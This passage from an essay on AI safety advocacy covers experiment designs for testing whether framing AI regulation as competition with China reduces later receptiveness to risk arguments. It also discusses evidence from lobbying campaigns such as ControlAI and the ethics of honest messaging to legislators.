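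Lo and colleagues describe several ways to deal with dropout. Researchers can give more weight to returners who resemble the people who left, offer some of the missing people more money to answer, or calculate how far the missing answers could change the result. Suppose 60% of each group returns, and half of those returners support a slowdown. If everyone missing from the first group opposed it and everyone missing from the second supported it, true support would be 30% in the first group and 70% in the second. The real difference could therefore be anything from 40 points in one direction to 40 points in the other.

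One way to reduce dropout after the first article is to ask the baseline questions in a separate survey a week earlier. The least committed participants will then drop out before they have read anything. The results will describe a narrower group of people, but the comparison between articles will still be fair.

### Other ways to get a misleading answer

The competitive article might be better written than the risk article. Researchers can ask a separate group to rate the articles beforehand, as Druckman and colleagues did with their health care frames. They can also match length and tone, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* did with its descriptions of rival AI rules. But articles of equal length can still differ in strength, so it would be safer to have several people write a version of each. If all the competitive versions have similar later effects, the argument they share is the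 likely cause. A large effect from only one version would suggest that its wording was responsible.

Ceiling effects are likely on the testing question. In the seven-country survey, even the less popular kinds of AI regulation scored above the midpoint of the scale, so many people may have little room to become more favourable. If there is a ceiling effect, answers will cluster at the top of the scale before anyone has read the risk argument. Asking about a slowdown with a stated drawback, such as letting China catch up, should spread the answers out.

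Some participants will notice that they have read two articles about AI and guess what the researchers hope to find. Researchers can make this less likely by mixing the AI questions with others, and they can ask at the end what participants thought the study was about. If an effect appears only among those who guessed correctly, that is evidence that guessing caused it, but not proof, because guessers may differ from everyone else in other ways. Jordan and colleagues ran into this problem. Effects shrank by 54% among people who correctly reported whether their answers had changed and by only 2% among the rest, but the messages had influenced who reported correctly.

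News during the study is harder to control. If another AI system escapes from a laboratory in the second week, every group will hear about it, so the comparison between groups will remain fair, but the result will describe people who have just been frightened. People who read the neutral article and then another unrelated one show how much opinion changed for reasons outside the study. Starting a new batch of participants each month would show whether the result holds in weeks with less alarming news.

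### When the study finds nothing

Suppose 3,140 people finish in each cell and the risk argument moves both groups equally. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about -0.07 to 0.07 standard deviations. If the risk argument normally moves people by 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers could rule out a loss of much more than a third of its effect.

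With 200 people per cell, the interval would extend 0.28 either side, so the competitive frame could have completely cancelled the risk argument's effect. Both studies would report "no significant effect", and a campaigner who read only that phrase would find them equally reassuring. Researchers should say in advance how large a loss would matter, then report whether their interval excludes it. Even a narrow interval describes only the effect of one more article on people who have already heard years of talk about an AI race.

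### What 42 people can't settle

One pilot experiment recruited 42 people from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk. About half imagined that they were the US president and that China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. They had to decide whether to authorise a military strike, which their advisers unanimously recommended. All 42 then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years.

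People who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four. Their average for mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres was 28%, compared with 23% in the other group, and for a robust mutual pause it was 19%, compared with 13%. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

This is weak evidence that frightening stories about conflict encourage cooperation. Two groups of 21 have 80% power only for effects of about 0.86 standard deviations, which is very large for a short text. If the true effect on one question were 0.2, the study would have had about a 10% chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate would have been at least three times too large. The four increases aren't independent evidence, because the same people answered all four questions. The participants were also making forecasts, and someone can expect a treaty after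 a crisis without wanting one now.

Another experiment gave 40 Americans much the same scenario and found no significant change in their attitudes to cooperation. This doesn't refute the first experiment, since the second was just as small and asked about attitudes instead of forecasts. Agreement that no single country should control superintelligent AI also averaged above 6 out of 7, so it had little room to rise.

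The second experiment found that 90% of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20% of liberals. A small sample can reveal a gap that wide, but the effect of one article a month later will almost certainly be much smaller. Pilots like these are useful for checking whether people understand the scenario and whether their answers start too close to either end of the scale to shift, but the pilots' estimates shouldn't guide the choice of message.

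### Officials

Even if 200 officials agreed to take part, which is optimistic, each of the four cells would hold only 50. The study could then reliably detect a loss of receptiveness only if it were about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Highly educated professionals are easier to recruit but imperfect substitutes. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. They also had no voting record to defend.

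Researchers can learn more from a small group of officials by having each one judge both frames, in random order, and comparing her two ratings. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reanalysed a study of 453 people in which this method cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. The estimate is unbiased only if the first message changes the second rating by the same average amount in both orders. Otherwise, the estimate is off by half the difference between those amounts.

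Researchers studying later receptiveness are looking for this kind of unequal influence, so they can't assume it away. They can't easily test for it either. When Liu and Zhang altered the data to give one order an extra carryover of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, the standard test missed it. Having officials judge both frames is therefore a good way to learn which one they prefer today, but it doesn't reliably show how the first frame affected their judgment of the second.

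Emails reach more officials and don't require them to fill in surveys. Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. An organisation could email the same number, sending half the competitive frame and half the risk frame, then invite all of them to a briefing on loss of control six months later. If about 5% normally accepted, the experiment could detect a difference of roughly 1.5 percentage points. Acceptance would measure interest in the later argument rather than agreement with it. Staff in different offices also talk to each other, so some would hear both frames.

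### Campaigns and free choice

One article is a weak test of what forty meetings might do, so a long campaign might have a later effect even if the article has none. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* suggested testing op-eds and videos after its short messages changed little. A stronger message would also increase the study's statistical power, as EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power* explains.

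To imitate a campaign, researchers could send weekly messages for three months, much as the German trials sent electricity tips, then wait four weeks before presenting the risk argument. The gap matters because an effect that lasts is more worrying than one that depends on constant reminders. Some participants should receive one message and others twelve. If receptiveness falls further with more messages, repetition is probably contributing to the loss.

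People outside experiments also choose what to read. *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* compared an experiment that taught people facts about Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, with what the public learned from the news. Only people who saw the facts in their preferred news source, or who were unsure of them at the start, learned as much as the experiment's participants. An experiment that makes everyone read an article may therefore overstate the article's effect on the public, most of whom would skip it.

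Between the two surveys, researchers could give a random half of the participants access to a website with equal numbers of articles on competition with China, danger and unrelated subjects, and record which articles they open. They could fairly compare participants who had access with those who didn't, but not readers of different articles, because people who chose articles about China probably already held different views from those who chose articles about danger.

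Testing whether free choice changes the loss of receptiveness would involve comparing eight averages. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would require about 6,280 people to finish in each of the eight cells. Few research teams could afford that, so it makes sense to run the simpler study first and add the website only if the competitive frame has a later effect.

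## Choosing a message for a given audience and request

An advocate meeting a legislator next week doesn't have time to wait for a study with 20,900 recruits. He has to choose a message using the existing evidence, which mostly means deciding what he wants from her, both now and later.

### Five choices, in order

He should start with the request, written as something she could vote on. Which reason he gives probably matters much less if he is asking for a testing law than if he is asking for a pause.

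The advocate next considers what he may ask for later. He also considers his colleagues' plans, because his listener is unlikely to distinguish between the safety groups that visit her. Many advocates can't say what their later request will be. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that useful AI policies keep changing with the technology, so a campaign built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would be unworkable today. But an advocate can usually say whether a later request is likely to reduce the country's lead in AI.

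He can then check whether his reason supports both requests. "Testing keeps us ahead of China" supports testing but counts against a pause, while "nobody knows how to control this" supports both.

An advocate should then find out what worries the listener, preferably by asking. Advocates may underestimate how worried people already are. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner where the other guests' boldest warning was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. One dinner is weak evidence, but when a congressional subcommittee discussed AI in April 2026, the conversation also turned to existential risk, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026). Other members were worried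 about chatbots handling government data.

Last, he should ask whether he believes the reason himself. If he thinks honesty is a duty, a "no" here overrides everything above it.

### When an early gain is worth a later loss

Suppose the competitive frame would win 4 points more support for a testing law than the risk frame would. If its effect lasted in full, it would also cost 6 points of support for a slowdown two years later, and the advocate cares three times as much about the slowdown. These numbers are all invented. If p is the share of the effect that lasts until the second request, the competitive frame's overall advantage is:

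4 − (3 × 6 × p) = 4 − 18p

This reaches zero when p is 4 ÷ 18, or about 22%. If more than that persists, the advocate would have done better with the risk frame. Which frame is better depends heavily on his plans.

| Situation | Overall advantage | The competitive frame loses if |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 − 18p | More than 22% of the effect persists |
| The slowdown matters only as much as the testing law | 4 − 6p | More than 67% persists |
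| There is an even chance that he never asks for a slowdown | 4 − 9p | More than 44% persists |
| The frame gains only 1 point now | 1 − 18p | More than about 6% persists |
| Nobody plans a later request | 4 | It can't lose |

The last row describes a trade association that wants only testing. It can ethically use the competitive frame if the claim is true, but a safety group that visits the same legislator two years later may find the legislator less receptive to safety arguments.

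No AI study has measured p. In the health care experiment, readers who could choose their own articles kept 36% of one frame's effect and 86% of the other's after three weeks and a set of opposing articles, while readers who could not choose kept none. If those figures applied here, the competitive frame would be the worse choice for the legislator, who chooses what she reads, and the better choice for a voter who forgets about AI until the next message. One experiment on another subject is weak support for that conclusion.

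An advocate who is unsure about p needs only his average estimate of it. If he thinks it equally likely that nothing lasts and that 60% lasts, the average is 30%, and the frame does worse by 1.4 points.

The 4-point gain is as doubtful as the loss. State legislators' offices engaged equally with emails about competition and emails about ethics, and voters liked testing for national security less than ordinary safety testing. If the competitive frame gains nothing now, any lasting harm makes it the worse choice. But when a bill is one vote short, a few points can be worth far more than the formula implies.

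### Saying the danger plainly

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks advocates should name the problem that actually worries them. He argues that an advocate who talks only about AI and biological weapons uses up attention that should have gone to loss of control, and may exasperate a politician by coming back a year later to say that everyone is going to die. He also thinks people can tell when something is "fishy".

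Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California AI testing bill that the governor vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that it was already slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson from Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who attacked AI regulation as a burden on innovation. He thought they hadn't understood that the regulation was about extinction, and he found this understandable because people who expect everyone to die don't usually respond by asking for annual reports. He admits that the case doesn't show whether he or his friend was right.

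That argument is also a problem for the risk frame. If the advocate tells the legislator that millions could die and then asks only for a test, she may wonder why he wants so little. He needs to explain that testing is a first step and say roughly what might follow.

One commenter objected that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the wider conversation. So he was willing to give up some support now for more receptiveness later, as in the break-even example.

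His evidence is mostly praise for the book. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. That is a surprisingly good result for such a blunt message, but most elected officials declined to comment, and writing a blurb is a much smaller commitment than casting a vote.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has better evidence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes asking British parliamentarians to sign a statement that opens with "the risk of extinction from AI". Staffers and MPs had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. The statement asked only for binding regulation, and as the lawmakers learned more, ControlAI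 moved on to the case for prohibiting superintelligence. In December 2025, some MPs called for prohibition during debates.

This is a real case in which a smaller request was followed by a larger one, with the danger stated from the start. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same people would have responded if they had heard about economic competition first. The statement also says that superintelligence would compromise national security, and ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* describes the signatories as recognising a "national security threat". The case is therefore better evidence for putting the danger first than for leaving out other arguments.

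The signatures may also mean less than they appear to. A reader commenting on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay by the originator of ControlAI's strategy, counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the 112 signatories. The reader looked up five of them and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. The essay's author replied by pointing to two debates in the House of Lords.

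### Building a coalition on everyday harms

Other advocates think plain talk of extinction will never bring in enough people. In March 2026, a protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The essay argues that worries about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres could bring a much larger public into AI politics and get extinction risk onto the agenda. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, calls these subjects "side roads to get to the destination".

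In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, jobs and children came first and existential risk came last. This supports opening with jobs or children, but nobody has tested whether doing so makes people more receptive to safety arguments later.

Leicht argues that people join a movement for specific requests, and that a change of goal can feel to them like betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with many different reasons behind a single policy, but its leaders couldn't get them to support another one. Leicht adds that a visible effort to recruit the public would make even genuine support look manufactured. He thinks 99 senators voted against a ban on state AI laws partly because the opposition to it looked like a real grassroots movement.

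The mismatch between reasons and requests could be worse here than with China. Leicht notes that if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, it would look like a victory but could be counterproductive. People who joined because of harmful chatbots might reasonably leave at that point.

Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies in the Transformer essay that Congress will legislate anyway, and that organised constituencies will decide what the law says. Leicht isn't against all organising, but he prefers narrow, single-issue groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse material. An advocate could also tell coalition partners at the outset that he wants more than they do. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends being open about the agenda even where partners' reasons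 "don't fully overlap". That should reduce the sense of betrayal, though fewer partners may join.

### Speaking to conservatives in their own terms

Geoffrey Miller's *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025) shows how far an advocate can adapt his language without changing his request. Miller, a psychology professor, told the conference that superintelligence would be ruinous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He put extinction first but said people often seemed unconcerned by it, and he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate, and called superintelligence a "false god".

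Miller said that the United States and China were racing off a cliff and that an American superintelligence would destroy what Americans value. Unlike most messages aimed at nationalists, this argument still holds if America loses its lead. Miller reports good questions and interest from conservative media, but he didn't measure anyone's opinion.

The commenter Kaj Sotala objected that Miller had demonised everyone connected with building AI, including much of the AI safety community. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the people who had done the most work on the problem. Miller answered that stigma was the main power available. If Sotala is right, the talk could make listeners more willing to stop AI but less willing to hear a safety researcher explain how to test it.

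Miller told his audience that he was a conservative, a patriot and a parent, so he was speaking as one of them. An advocate who isn't conservative would have to pretend in order to make the same appeal. *The current AI strategic landscape* expresses "zero interest" in doing that and would leave such appeals to people who mean them.

### Using the national interest where it is true

Some national-interest arguments are plainly true. A foreign government could steal a powerful model, and a model that nobody could control would endanger the country that built it. Security officials need to hear both arguments, and advocates shouldn't avoid them for fear of sounding nationalist.

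The risk is that she draws a different conclusion from the same fact. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was thinking about the real problem. Even a visitor who never mentions China needs an answer about China, and if the visitor is asking for a pause, that answer probably has to include how China would stop too.

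The risk of theft is a good argument for guarding data centres, and an advocate who wants only that loses little by not raising loss of control yet. An advocate who wants a pause should argue that an uncontrollable model threatens its owner.

### Honesty as a duty and as a tactic

Advocates of candour often argue both that it works and that it is a duty. García Martínez, for example, calls honesty both "an asset" and "an obligation". She advises against changing a message to please one party because people will notice the inconsistency. That is a practical reason for honesty, but the obligation would apply even if nobody noticed.

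Only the tactical argument for honesty depends on evidence about the message's effects. If a large experiment found that the competitive frame did not reduce later receptiveness to safety arguments, an advocate who was honest for tactical reasons would have less reason to mention the danger. An advocate who thought he owed the legislator the truth would have as much reason as before.

Hardly anyone defends telling a politician something false. A harder case is the lobbyist who tells her that testing helps exports, and believes it, but would never have come to see her for that reason. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* argues that someone at an AI policy organisation who believes in extinction risk should make that abundantly clear. The lobbyist might answer that politicians expect visitors to appeal to their interests, and so aren't deceived. That answer seems fair for a single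 meeting about exports, but it is weaker after forty meetings if she has come to think exports are what he cares about.

Soares's standard is easier to meet than his reputation for bluntness suggests. It lets an advocate tell a senator their own views, add that the senator needn't agree, and offer to work together where their interests overlap. What an advocate can honestly say also depends on what they believe. One commenter saw many ways that a movement to stop AI could make things worse, and said he couldn't honestly call for a stop without being more specific. He would mislead people if he spoke with Soares's confidence.

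The tactical case depends on listeners detecting insincerity, which they sometimes do. A commenter on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* called ControlAI's past campaign against deepfakes misleading and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. The essay's author denied that the campaign had misled anyone, but he was still having to argue about it after ControlAI had moved on.

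### One message, rewritten three ways

The original is the competitive sentence from the legislator's first visitors: "Companies should test their models before release, because that is how we stay ahead of China." An advocate who believes it, but also fears loss of control, could say instead:

- Risk first: "Nobody can yet promise to control the most powerful AI models, and losing control of one could cost millions of lives. Companies should test them before release. The tests are cheap enough that we would keep our lead over China."
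- Limit stated: "Companies should test their models before release, because reliable models keep us ahead of China. We should test them even if it costs us some of that lead, because a model that nobody can stop would threaten us too."
- Both reasons: "Companies should test their models before release, because reliable models keep us ahead of China and because tests can catch a model that might escape our control."

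The risk-first version is the best choice for someone who expects to ask for a slowdown. Its last sentence answers an objection, and the speaker can drop it later without contradicting himself. ControlAI's signatures are the closest evidence from politics, and the environmental experiments give some reason to expect that the original reason will carry over to other requests. No experiment has varied the order of the reasons in an AI message. One Effective Altruism Forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives the opposite advice.

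The limit in the second version, "even if it costs us some of that lead," helpfully makes the speaker bring up the danger, because he can't justify giving up some of the lead by appealing to the lead. It also tells the legislator in advance that the two goals may conflict. Nobody has tested whether this protects a later argument, and it could backfire by pointing out a conflict she hadn't noticed. Polls in which most people would keep safety rules even if that slowed development suggest that the sentence won't shock many voters, but they don't measure its effect on anyone's opinion.

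The evidence for giving both reasons is discouraging. In a very small experiment, students who read both reasons for car-sharing recycled no more than the control group, and the energy advertisement with both reasons did slightly worse than the environmental one. Neither result is about AI. The bigger weakness of giving both reasons is that it leaves unclear what happens when they conflict, so the legislator can remember whichever one she prefers.

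### Signs that a frame is doing harm

Most campaigns will never run an experiment, but they can watch how supporters behave.

- Supporters drop a safety measure once somebody tells them that it would slow the country down. An advocate can find this out early by asking whether they would still support testing if it delayed American models by six months.
- Politicians repeat the reason without the request, or use it to argue for fewer rules.
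- The request shrinks to fit the reason, as when a testing proposal leaves out military systems.
- Officials worry more about AI every year, but only about what foreigners might do with it. The writer of *The current bottleneck is political will* thinks policymakers in general are "still worried about the wrong risks", though he or she runs an advocacy think tank and admits the conflict of interest.
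- Allies accuse the campaign of changing its story when it makes a larger request.
- The campaign's own staff stop mentioning the danger, even in meetings where it would be welcome.

Any of these can have another cause. A senator who stops supporting testing when she hears about a delay may never have cared about it, and she might have lost interest a year earlier if the campaign had talked about risk. To tell the difference, a campaign could randomly choose which true reason each office hears first, record the choice, and later ask every office the same question about a delay.

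Comparing 40 offices would reveal only a large effect. Suppose 15 of the 20 offices that heard about danger first still support testing, compared with 8 of the 20 that heard about China. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 5% of the time. A campaign that saw such a gap would have good reason to change its opening message before asking any of those offices for a slowdown.
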